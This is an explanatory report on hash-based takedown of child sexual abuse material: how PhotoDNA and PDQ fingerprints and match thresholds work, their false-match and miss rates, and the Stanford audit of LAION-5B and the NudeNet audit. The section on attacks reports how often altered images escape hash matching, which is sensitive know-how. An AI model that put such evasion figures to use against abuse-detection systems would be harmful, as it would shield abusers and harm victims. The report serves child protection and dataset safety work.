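# Hash-Based Takedown for Training Data and Generative Models

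## How hash-based takedown works, and what changes with training data and models

Hash-based takedown is a way to find and remove known illegal images and videos online. A child protection organisation confirms that a file is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning an image or video that shows the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. It then computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and adds the hash to a list. Online services compute the same kind of hash for files their users upload. When an upload's hash matches one on the list, the service removes the file and reports it.

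Microsoft and Dartmouth College began developing PhotoDNA, the best-known hash-based system, in 2009 because the same sexual abuse images of the same children kept circulating. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of such images in the United States. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files sent to the organisation.

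AI image generators have given hash lists a possible second use. They learn from billions of pictures, many of them copied from the public web, which contains abuse material. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of instances of known CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset behind the generator Stable Diffusion. Dataset builders might be able to check files against a list as platforms do, and the lists might even help to govern the generators. Whether that works depends on some features that are easy to overlook because platforms nearly always have them.

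### One image, from the hotline to the police

When an analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline for this material, finds an image on a web page, an assessor grades its severity in one of three legal categories and records what it shows. A separate team then checks the grading. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, a person views every image. When assessors can't decide from the image alone, for instance because the person shown might be 17 or 19, they consult police intelligence on identified victims in the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database. IWF adds the image's hash to the list only after these checks. NCMEC similarly requires its analysts to review a file at least three times before they share its hash.

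An image that has been through this process is known material. Everything else is unlisted, however plainly illegal it may be.

When a user uploads a copy of the image to a photo-sharing service, the service's software computes the copy's hash and looks for it on the list, without anyone opening the picture. If there is a match, the service takes the file down and reports it to NCMEC or another authority. It may also act against the account, according to *Understanding CSAM detection* by the industry group Tech Coalition. The chat network Kik, an early user of the cloud version of PhotoDNA, checked profile photos during upload. When it found a match, it removed the photo, reported it and deleted the user's account.

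NCMEC then makes the reports available to law enforcement. In 2025 it received 21.3 million reports, containing 61.8 million files. It classes a report as a referral if it has enough information to act on, such as user details and a likely location, and as informational if it has too little or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. Once staff have labelled a file, NCMEC's systems use its hash to recognise it in later reports, so staff see fewer duplicates and can spend more time on new images, which may show a child who is still in danger.

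Some copies are on services that never checked the upload, so organizations send those services removal notices. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 in 2025, and takedown took 2.6 days on average. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs a much larger operation, Project Arachnid, which combines automated detection with analysts in 17 countries. By July 2026 it had processed more than 176 billion images and issued more than 141 million notices, according to Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*.

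### Exact and approximate fingerprints

Two kinds of hash do this work, and they fail in different ways.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, depends on every bit of a file. If two files have the same hash, they are, for practical purposes, identical. Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, points out that the same functions check file integrity and secure passwords all over the internet. Saving a picture in another format gives it an entirely different cryptographic hash, even though it looks the same. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, call these hashes "by design, completely useless for detecting similar materials" in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*. Many of these format changes are accidental, since the services people use to share pictures often convert them.

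A perceptual hash describes how an image looks, so it changes little when someone resizes, recompresses or slightly alters the image. (*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls this "soft" hashing, as opposed to "hard" hashing.) PhotoDNA converts the image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and gives each square a numerical value. These values make up the hash.

PDQ, which Facebook uses and released as open source in August 2019, shrinks the image and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 block of the resulting numbers. Numbers above the block's median become 1s and the rest become 0s, which gives 256 bits. Recompression leaves most of these bits unchanged because they record broad patterns of light and dark, and recompression mostly disturbs fine detail.

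Because a perceptual hash may shift slightly, the software counts the bits that differ between two hashes, a number called the Hamming distance. If a listed image has the eight-bit hash 10110010 and an upload has the hash 10110110, the two differ only in the sixth bit, so their distance is 1. An upload with the hash 01110100 differs from the listed image in the first, second, sixth and seventh bits, so its distance is 4. The service chooses a match threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. With a threshold of 2, the software treats 10110110 as a copy of the listed image and lets 01110100 through.

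Real hashes are longer, which leaves a wider gap between the distances for altered copies and those for unrelated images. For PDQ's 256-bit hashes, Dalins and colleagues give a recommended threshold of about 30 differing bits, and expect two randomly chosen hashes to differ in 128 on average. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be 8 (the square root of 256 × ½ × ½), and a distance of 30 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average. But images of one genre tend to share a composition, and Dalins and colleagues found that some bit positions leaned one way, particularly among the abuse images in their test. The threshold therefore has to be chosen empirically. A higher one catches more altered copies but also produces more collisions, which are different images whose hashes match.

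Dataset builders already use the same distance calculation to remove duplicates. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of captioned images, did so with the help of a 64-bit perceptual hash. Groups of images at distance 2 were visually indistinguishable copies that differed in compression or a few pixels. At distance 4, the groups still held re-encodings of a single image, but with slight differences in resolution or colour.

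Hashes from different algorithms cannot be compared, so the list and the service must use the same algorithm. When the Tech Coalition wanted Google and Meta to be able to match against NCMEC's known videos, NCMEC and the child safety organisation Thorn first had to rehash more than 220,000 videos in the two companies' formats, according to Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. Rehashing requires the original files, which very few organisations may lawfully hold, so a dataset builder who prefers a newer fingerprint cannot simply convert the list.

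### Who keeps the lists, and who may use them

Three organisations keep the lists that matter most here.

| Organisation | Size of list | Access |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC (United States) | more than 12.1 million hashes shared, end of 2025 | 78 companies, by their own choice |
| IWF (United Kingdom) | 3,224,085 hashes, end of 2025 | 54 subscribing members in 2025 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million MD5 image hashes supplied to one dataset builder, March 2024 | service providers, through a free matching tool; other hotlines on request |

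The Canadian figure comes from LAION (2024), the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, which received the hashes in order to clean its dataset.

Adding the rows together may count the same image several times, because NCMEC hosts a sharing platform that carries hashes from all three organisations, according to Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*. A list of MD5 hashes also counts files rather than pictures, because each re-saved copy of a picture has its own MD5 hash.

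A hash list protects only the services that use it, and relatively few do. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 filed reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the companies' reports. NCMEC's list goes to 78 companies, though others can check uploads through PhotoDNA's cloud service or the Canadian Centre's tool.

Access to the hash lists is deliberately restricted, even when the matching software is public. PDQ's software is public, and Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, presented its release as a help to smaller developers and non-profits. Under mainly American law, according to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, the general public may not have the hashes, but hotlines, the police and AI developers may. Developers can get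 them from bodies such as NCMEC for matching and reporting. PhotoDNA's cloud service is open to businesses that host users' content, but a third party vets each applicant, and customers agree to let Microsoft audit their use, according to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*.

AI developers may hold the fingerprints, but with narrow exceptions they may not look at the material or train on it. A developer who gets a match has to trust the hotline's judgement, because the developer cannot lawfully examine the image.

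### Training data, and the models made from it

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description. It learns to do this from a training corpus of captioned images. Some corpora contain the image files themselves, so whoever holds them can hash every one. Others are link datasets, which contain captions and web addresses, and each user has to download the images.

LAION-5B is the best-known link dataset. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the short description that a browser can show or read aloud in place of a picture. They downloaded the images, used an AI model to measure how well each one matched its text, and discarded about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. For each of the remaining 5.85 billion pairs, they published a row of data containing an identifier,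 the image's address, the text, the image's dimensions and a few automatic scores, while the images themselves stayed on their original sites. LAION has described its datasets as offering "only links to content on the public web, with no images".

The publisher of a link dataset has a long table of links and may have no images. The images are on other people's websites, where they can vanish or change, and on the disks of everyone who has downloaded them. Nobody can compute an image's hash from its address alone. LAION could check its table against the hotlines' lists because it had hashes of the images from early 2023, computed to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset through old links.

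Link datasets are still in regular use. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (October 2026) lists two of them, LAION-2B and COYO-700M, among its sources of training images. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (October 2026) describes a corpus drawn partly from ReLAION, the cleaned successor of LAION-5B, and the large collection DataComp. Its developers started with about 5 billion images and kept about 3 billion after removing duplicates and AI-generated pictures. They did no further filtering at that stage, relying on the filters already applied to the source datasets. A flaw in a widely used dataset can therefore pass into later datasets and the models trained on them.

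During training, software adds random noise to a picture from the corpus and gives the noisy version to the model along with the caption. The model estimates what the noise has hidden. The software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the next estimate. After millions of such steps over billions of pictures, the model can gradually produce a new image from only noise and a caption.

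Training produces a file of numbers called weights. MOSS-Image's generator has 5 billion weights and was trained on about 3 billion images. With fewer than two weights per image, it cannot be storing them all, although a model may memorise particular items. A hash of the weights file would identify that exact file but would not show which images were used to train it.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *SeFi-Image* (2026) shows the usual order: a large first round of training, a second on 9 million captioned images, and a final round under a much stricter quality standard. Anyone can also download and keep an open-weight model, fine-tune it on pictures they choose, and share the result. Kale and colleagues report that offenders do this with abuse material.

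### The argument for extending takedown

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends that those who collect future datasets check their images against hash lists of known material. LAION, whose own filters had let through links to such material, also urged other dataset builders to obtain lists from the hotlines. Kale and colleagues describe hash matching of training data as something developers can already do. Hash matching is inexpensive, spares people from looking at the images, and draws on years of careful human judgement.

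To carry the method all the way from platforms to datasets and models, however, one has to assume four things:

1. The harmful item is on a list.
2. A match identifies it.
3. Every copy can be reached.
4. Removing the copy ends the harm.

For a file on a platform all four are roughly true, for reasons that have as much to do with platforms as with hashes.

Hash lists often include the harmful item because people share the same material repeatedly. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, 48% were unique, as were only 28% of the 26.3 million videos. These figures probably overstate how much harmful material the lists cover, since many of the reports come from hash matching, which can find only what somebody has already seen. New material also keeps appearing. IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025 and added 317,101 of them to its list as newly identified.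 Platforms find some unlisted material with classifiers, models that estimate whether an image belongs to a category even if nobody has reviewed it. Lists always lag somewhat behind new material, but they can still stop a great deal of recirculation.

A match can identify the item because a person has reviewed each entry and because real copies are much closer to the original in hash distance than chance resemblances are. Ordinary handling on a platform also changes a picture's perceptual hash fairly little. When Dalins and colleagues converted police images to other file formats, 99.96% stayed within PDQ's recommended threshold. A platform can also correct mistakes, because it still has the upload and knows whose account it came from, so a person can review the case and the user can appeal. Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer and a firm defender of the technology, says there must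 be robust redress for false positives.

The assumption that takedown can reach every copy is the most generous of the four, even here, because a hash list can't remove a copy on a private hard drive. A platform can reach everything on its own servers that its software can read, however long ago a user uploaded it, and can delete a file without asking anyone else. If the same picture is uploaded again, there or on any other platform that uses the list, the same check will run again. Takedown can work without destroying all copies at once, as long as most people would come across them in a limited number of places, each with an operator who can act or at least receive a notice.

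Removing a copy of an image from a platform prevents the further injury to the child each time somebody views or shares that copy. This is the harm that the hotlines set out to reduce, though removal does not undo the original abuse. If a generator has already learned from the image, removing the image does not change the generator's weights.

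## What a match proves, and how often it is wrong

A dataset builder is usually not allowed to look at a matched picture, so the match has to serve as the evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of hash.

A cryptographic match means that the file is identical to one a hotline has reviewed. Comparing all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B with the 14 million MD5 hashes that LAION received would give a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of even one accidental match (the number of comparisons divided by 2¹²⁸, the number of possible MD5 hashes). The list itself could still be wrong. In its security review of a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple (2021) assumed that a list might contain innocent images, either by mistake or because a government had forced them in. It planned to use only hashes that at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, had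 supplied independently. A dataset builder could do the same, but the list would be shorter.

A perceptual match proves less, and how much less depends on the match threshold.

### How far apart copies and unrelated pictures are

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random, about 50 million pairs in all. The PDQ hashes of unrelated photographs differed in half of their 256 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits, which is almost exactly what coin tosses would produce.

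They then altered 250,000 of the photographs and compared each altered version with its original. Heavy recompression changed between two and three bits of the hash on average, enlargement about six, and reduction to a Windows thumbnail about 18. These averages are all within PDQ's recommended threshold of about 30 bits. But some other everyday edits, which leave a picture easy to recognise, moved the hash most of the way towards that of an unrelated image, and one moved it the whole way. No threshold can catch these edits without also matching unrelated pictures.

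Some pairs also fell far from the averages. One recompressed copy differed from its original in 45% of its bits, and one pair of supposedly unrelated photographs differed in only 10 bits. The second pair may have been the same photograph saved twice, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical bit for bit.

They could not test PhotoDNA, because Microsoft controls access to it. Steinebach (2024) did test it in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, under normal use and without deliberate attacks. A PhotoDNA hash consists of 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Steinebach measured the straight-line distance between two hashes, so the thresholds are on a different scale from PDQ's. One test used 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which makes false matches more likely than in a mixed collection.

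| Match threshold | Recompressed copies found | Copies found after a harder edit | Photographs that matched a different photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.6% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 150 | 98.8% | 16.5% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 85.5% | 0% |
| 250 | 100% | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.6% |

For recompressed copies, PhotoDNA finds nearly every copy without matching different photographs across a comfortable range of thresholds. That range is much narrower for the harder edit, and at a threshold of 500, about 19% of the photographs matched a different one. Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, but adds that a system checking billions of images against a large list might need a stricter one.

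The false matches also tended to be between related pictures. In a second test, Steinebach picked 600 images from a collection of 160,000 and looked for each one's nearest neighbour. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of one photograph. The next was two photographs taken moments apart, followed by two of giraffes in the same scene with their heads in different positions. PhotoDNA therefore sometimes matches different pictures of the same scene as well as copies of one picture. A picture from the same series as a listed image may be just as illegal, or it may be an innocent frame from before the abuse, and nobody can tell which from the match alone.

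### Longer lists produce more false matches

Software compares each item in a dataset with every hash on the list, so each added hash adds another chance of a false match. If a list has *N* entries and each comparison has probability *p* of a false match, the expected number of false matches per item is *N* × *p* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*).

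In their own test, they set PDQ's threshold to allow one false match in 10 million comparisons and searched a collection of about 99,000 images, so the rule predicts a false match for about 1% of new pictures. The test produced false matches for 267 of 26,820 pictures, or 1%. With a list of 10 million hashes, the same threshold would produce an average of one false match per picture checked.

Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a hash checked against a list of ten million entries needs a false-match rate of one in a billion comparisons to keep false matches below 1% of items. Their benchmark was too small to measure a rate that low. Even that rate is far too high for a dataset of billions, since 1% of LAION-5B is 58 million images. A hash would need a rate of one in 10¹⁵ comparisons to falsely flag only one item in 100 million against the same list.

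A hash also finds fewer copies when the threshold is stricter. At one false match in 10 million comparisons, PDQ found 49.5% of altered copies. This figure is an average over dozens of kinds of alteration, some severe, and PDQ found almost all the copies that were only compressed or resized. The images were also product photographs, and shops reuse designs. Kazempourradi and colleagues had removed near-copies from the collection before setting the threshold. When they left the near-copies in, the threshold had to be so strict that PDQ found only 21.4%. The other images in a collection can therefore matter as much as the choice of hash.

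### An illustration with 5.85 billion items

A dataset builder most wants to know what share of the flagged items are really on the list. That depends on the rate of false matches per item when each is compared with the whole list, and on how many listed images the dataset contains.

This example assumes that the software finds all 2,236 true matches in a dataset of 5.85 billion items. LAION removed that many links when it cleaned LAION-5B. The error rates are invented and do not measure mistakes in LAION's own work.

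| False matches per item checked | Expected false matches | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.1 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 58 | about 97% |
| 3 in 100 million | about 176 | about 93% |
| 1 in a million | about 5,850 | about 28% |

True matches occur in only about one in 2.6 million items, so even a false-match rate of one in a million makes most of the flags wrong. False matches outnumber true ones whenever the false-match rate is higher than the rate of true matches.

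A cleaner dataset is harder to check because false matches make up more of the flags. If only 100 listed images were left, an error rate of one in 100 million would still produce about 58 false matches, and the share of flags that are correct would fall from 97% to about 63%.

How much false matches matter depends on what the builder does with the flags. Deleting 5,850 innocent images removes only one item in a million, which is a small loss to a training corpus. Amazon accepts even more false matches by deliberately scanning training data with an over-inclusive threshold. But if the builder reports every flag to a hotline, then at a false-match rate of one in a million, the hotline receives more than two false alarms for each real find. An auditor who counted the flags would overstate the amount of known abuse material more than threefold.

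### Where the published error rates come from

People usually quote the figure in the table's top row, one in 50 billion, for PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced it from a 2023 European Commission report to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA. Farid's report does not explain how he arrived at it. The same number appears in the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. Steinebach attributes an even lower figure, one in a trillion, to an NCMEC study, and suspects that this figure mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

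Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel then ran PhotoDNA on 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces and looked for different pictures whose hashes matched. They found one such pair at a stricter threshold and 32 at a looser one. They found none among the same number of photographs without people.

They report these results as the share of photographs that match any other photograph in the set, and estimate that among 100 million faces it would reach 0.51% at the stricter threshold and 16.1% at the looser one. The test compares every photograph with every other, so the share grows with the size of the set. A dataset builder instead compares each item with a list of fixed length, so these percentages do not apply to that comparison.

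The 202,599 photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, so the stricter threshold gave one false match in about 20 billion comparisons, and the looser one about one in 640 million. Against a list of ten million hashes, the stricter rate would mean a false match for about one face in 2,000. That is far more frequent than one in 50 billion, but the estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single falsely matched pair, and because the photographs were mostly frontal portraits, which resemble one another far more than the contents of a web dataset do.

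Faces did badly because similarly composed pictures tend to get similar hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied NeuralHash, the 96-bit perceptual hash that Apple developed for its scanning plan. On photographs without people, each bit was 1 about half the time. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits were clearly skewed towards 0 or 1, so the hashes of two unrelated faces agreed more often than chance would predict. The two researchers report similar behaviour in PhotoDNA. Dalins and colleagues saw a milder skew with PDQ on police images of abuse. False matches are therefore likely to fall mostly on pictures composed like those on the list.

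In the face test, PhotoDNA also missed 24.1% of same-image pairs at the stricter threshold and 17.8% at the looser one, compared with about 1% in Steinebach's test with recompressed copies. Much of the gap may exist because the tests defined a copy differently. Steinebach used software to make copies from an original, while the face test also counted separate shots in nearly the same pose, which a hotline would probably treat as separate images.

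Apple's test of NeuralHash came closest to the dataset builder's situation because it used a real list. Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse material with hashes from NCMEC's collection and got three false matches. It also tested about 500,000 images of adult pornography, which one might expect to be the hardest case, and got none. That is reassuring, but zero false matches in 500,000 images cannot rule out a rate as high as six in a million (with 95% confidence). For planning, Apple assumed a worst case of one in a million for each photograph. The third and fourth rows of the table show its measured and assumed rates.

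When academics warned about errors from scanning under proposed European rules, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied that critics had said the same of PhotoDNA years earlier and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". Long use on platforms is good evidence that people can manage the errors there, where staff can review a match and a user can appeal, but it is weaker evidence for a dataset builder. None of these tests used PhotoDNA or PDQ to compare a web-scale dataset with a real list, which would give the error rate the builder needs.

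### When somebody tries to fool the hash

The errors described so far have all been accidents. Academic work, some of it from 2026, has also reported altered images that escape a match and unrelated images made to match.

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 images and reached a more favourable conclusion, finding all three notably robust. The attacker in these tests could compute hashes but did not know how the algorithm worked, could try only a few thousand versions of each image, and could not distort the picture beyond a fixed limit.

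These limits explain much of the disagreement with earlier studies, some of which allowed millions of tries or much more visible distortion. Madden and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success. They counted an unrelated image as a match only if fewer than 10% of its hash bits differed from the target's, while an earlier study had accepted up to 30%. None of their attempts to force a match met the stricter standard.

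The paper's results for escaping a match are weaker than its summary suggests. The most successful method worked on 1% of images with PDQ and 28% with NeuralHash, but on 92% with PhotoDNA. When the researchers added small random changes to the hashes as a defence, the best result against PhotoDNA fell to 27%.

The test that produced the good result for PDQ counted an escape only if more than 30% of the hash's bits changed, on the grounds that most pairs of different images are at least that far apart. But PDQ's recommended threshold is about 30 bits, or 12% of the hash. An altered image whose hash differed in 20% of its bits would escape a service using that threshold, but the study would record it as a failed attack.

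Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later tested unaltered photographs, so their evaluation neither confirms nor refutes this study, but it shows that false matches can happen without an attacker. Apple reproduced all of their NeuralHash results, and the two researchers say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

### A system built to survive false matches

Apple's 2021 plan allowed for false matches. An iPhone would compute the NeuralHash of each photograph being uploaded to iCloud and compare it with an encrypted list. Neither the phone nor Apple could read the result of a single comparison. Apple could decrypt the matching items and see a small version of each picture only after an account passed a set number of matches, initially expected to be 30.

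Apple would then check those small versions with a second, independent perceptual hash. If that hash also matched, human reviewers would look at them. Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC only if the reviewers confirmed abuse material.

The 30-match requirement is the main safeguard against accidental flags. With an error rate of one in a million, a library of 100,000 photographs would have an average of 0.1 false matches, so reaching 30 by chance is practically impossible. Apple aimed for a chance below one in a trillion of wrongly flagging any given account. If errors are independent, a library would need nearly six million photographs to reach that chance.

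Real photo libraries contain many pictures of the same scene, and Steinebach found that such pictures have similar hashes. If one falsely matches, the others may too. Apple allowed for this kind of problem by assuming an error rate about 33 times the one it had measured.

Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* argues that the threshold is reasonable for accidental false matches but useless against deliberate ones, because someone who can make one innocent picture match can make 30. The second hash is meant to catch deliberate false matches, but according to the post it has to be secret as well as independent, or an attacker could make pictures that match both hashes. Human reviewers then catch any false matches that remain.

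Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Much of that criticism concerned scanning people's own devices, which a dataset builder does not do, so the design is still worth borrowing from.

### Why the main safeguard fails for a dataset

Counting matches per account works because the count is evidence about the account's owner. Someone who collects abuse material is likely to have many listed images, while an innocent person should have few false matches. Apple can therefore ignore any single match.

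A training dataset has no such owner. Its items come from all over the web, and the builder has to decide whether to keep each one. A second match elsewhere in the dataset is almost no evidence of whether the first is correct.

Apple's threshold of 30 matches doesn't help if the whole dataset is treated as one account. At an error rate of one in a million, 5.85 billion items would produce about 5,850 false matches, so the dataset would pass the threshold even if it contained no illegal images. At one in 100 million, it would still produce about 58. A builder who waited for 30 matches before acting could also leave up to 29 listed images in place, when the check is meant to remove every one.

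The second hash transfers better. If it wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of the first hash's false matches, the 5,850 false matches in the illustration would fall to about six, and the share of correct flags would rise from 28% to over 99%. This is optimistic, because two perceptual hashes may wrongly match the same similar-looking pictures, and the second will also reject some true copies. The builder would also need the list in both formats.

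That leaves human review, which most dataset builders are not allowed to do themselves. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the hotlines or the police would have to pick out the 2,236 real matches from about 8,090 flagged items.

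## Audits that found abuse material in training datasets

Two outside audits have found abuse material in training datasets, and both included human review, which most dataset builders cannot do. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory led the first audit, published in December 2023, which covered LAION-5B. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection published the second in October 2025. It covered NudeNet, a much smaller collection that researchers use to train software to detect nudity.

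### Why Stanford began looking

People suspected that LAION-5B contained links to abuse images before the audit. In 2021 Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, wrote in a public chat that the group had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and the entry was gone.

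Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, found that delay "highly questionable" and tipped off Thiel. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied to Champandard's public posts that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse material and found none.

Thiel's team started work in September 2023. It already used PhotoDNA to screen social media posts it collected for other research, so it could check a sample of entries that came with the tip. None matched, Thiel told Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

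Neither of these searches that found nothing was strong evidence that the dataset was clean. Thiel eventually reported about one suspected entry for every 1.8 million entries in the dataset. At that rate, about three in four random samples of 500,000 entries would contain none. The team therefore concentrated on entries more likely than average to be abuse material.

### How the team searched without looking

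The audit combined four kinds of evidence but relied mostly on perceptual matching. The team sent web addresses to PhotoDNA's cloud service, which fetched and checked each image so the researchers did not have to download it. Thiel recalled that the service accepted about five requests a second. Checking all 5.85 billion entries at that speed would take 37 years.

The second kind was exact matching. NCMEC gave the team access to cryptographic hashes of known material, and the team compared them with hashes already recorded for LAION's images. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it", since it misses altered copies. But unlike PhotoDNA's service, it can find a listed image whose link no longer works.

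The other two methods could find abuse images that hash lists alone would miss. A similarity search, which looks for images with related subject matter, suggested more entries to check. A classifier made by Thorn then estimated whether images that matched no list might still show abuse. The team ran it in a temporary cloud environment, again without anyone looking at the pictures. Thiel reports that, besides the known images, these methods found many new candidates that outside organisations later verified.

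The team passed the addresses of PhotoDNA matches and the classifier's strongest candidates to the Canadian Centre, whose staff may lawfully view such images. The staff classified each image as a type of abuse material, as something else, or as showing a person whose age they couldn't determine. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, its researchers viewed no abuse content.

Thiel expected a few of the hash matches to be false, so the team wanted the Centre to check them, although 404 Media described such matches as definite, known abuse material. There were probably not many false matches. The team ran hundreds of thousands of images through PhotoDNA, and at the error rate of one in a million that Apple assumed for planning, half a million images would produce an average of 0.5 false matches. Checking only the entries more likely to be abuse material makes each match more trustworthy,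 but it makes the total harder to interpret because those entries don't represent the rest of the dataset.

### Why news outlets printed different totals

The report's main figures are 3,226 suspected instances and the 1,008 of them that outside organisations had validated. News outlets also printed "hundreds", "more than 1,000", "at least 2,000" and 1,679.

The reported figures vary mostly because they count different things. Fortune (2023), carrying an Associated Press story, reported the larger figure of more than 3,200 suspected images. Hendrix used the validated figure. Stanford's own announcement mentions "hundreds" of known images, which leaves out the new candidates.

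The report, as quoted in The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*, gives 3,226 as the number of suspected dataset entries, not different pictures. A picture that appears at several web addresses can account for several entries. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) notes that some of the 1,008 validated images were in the dataset more than once, so the number of different pictures is smaller than either figure.

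Two reported totals match neither count. *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), from The Verge, gave 1,679, and 404 Media reported at least 2,000 entries in one passage, although it gave the usual figures at the top of the same article. The most likely explanation is that these totals came from earlier versions of the report. 404 Media received it before publication, and Stanford's catalogue lists seven modifications between 21 December 2023 and April 2024. The catalogue gives only the dates of these changes, so this remains a guess.

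Of the 3,226 suspected entries, 1,008 were validated. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed rather than rejected, so the gap is not an error rate. The Centre confirmed matches "where possible", and a reviewer cannot confirm an image that is no longer online. The 1,008 is best read as a minimum, and the 3,226 as a count of credible suspicions. 404 Media reported that the 2,236 links LAION later removed include the 1,008.

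### Why the true number is probably higher

Thiel's report calls its result "inherently a significant undercount" and gives four reasons. Two of them are that industry hash lists are incomplete and that the automatic content ratings that helped narrow the search make mistakes, so the team never checked some relevant entries. According to The Register, the team examined just over 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset.

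The other two reasons are that about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and that the team had no access to the original images LAION had downloaded when it built the dataset. Anyone who had downloaded the missing images earlier might still have them, and a model might have been trained on them, but an auditor in late 2023 could no longer examine them.

Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher, and perhaps as much as 50%. If the dead links had led to abuse material as often as the live ones, the total would be 43% higher (1 divided by 0.7), which is within that range. Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures because hosts have more reason to remove them, and this would raise the total further.

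Thiel also had a "gut feeling" that the true number was two to five times what the team had found. The team had found 3,226 suspected entries, so the cautious estimate gives a total of about 4,200 to 4,800, and the gut feeling gives about 6,500 to 16,000. Some uncertainty would remain even if every image were available, because the dataset also contained many intimate pictures, probably published without consent, of people whose age nobody could establish.

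The 1,008 images turned up among 32 million entries that the team had chosen because they were more likely to be abuse material. The rest of the dataset should contain such images at a far lower rate. Applying the sample's rate to the whole dataset gives about 184,000 images, which would therefore overstate the total.

Even 16,000 entries would be fewer than three in a million, but that proportion matters little to the people in the pictures or to anyone who had downloaded the whole dataset. The images included Canadian victims, according to CKPG Today's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023), and the Canadian Centre's Lloyd Richardson called the finding "another slap in the face to victims". Thiel's report notes that a copy whose images were downloaded even in late 2023 would contain thousands of illegal ones. The count does not measure how far these images shaped the models trained on them.

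### How the images had escaped earlier checks

Many of the links led to mainstream platforms, including some that scan uploads for known material. Thiel attributes this to platforms usually checking a picture only once, at upload. They may never have checked pictures uploaded before they began scanning, and they may have missed others because a hotline added the hashes to its list only later. The web crawl that LAION used included posts more than ten years old.

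Thiel's explanation was a charitable assumption about the platforms, made without tracing the history of each image. Still, it shows a weakness in ordinary takedown, since a platform may not recheck old uploads when the hash list grows. Thiel recommended that platforms rescan old material despite the computing required.

LAION had also run its own filter, which used an AI model to compare images with a set of unwanted concepts. Thiel thought some of the concepts were badly chosen and said LAION could have removed "100% of all known samples" if it had worked with a child safety organisation. That claim covers only images already on hash lists, and it is a little optimistic because perceptual hashes miss some altered copies. Still, LAION could have caught much of what the audit found with existing tools.

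### The NudeNet audit

Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contains the images themselves. Its makers collected more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult sites, and researchers could download them starting in June 2019, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. The dataset was used to train a nudity classifier, a common tool in content moderation. People trying to keep sexual images off platforms may therefore have stored abuse material without knowing it.

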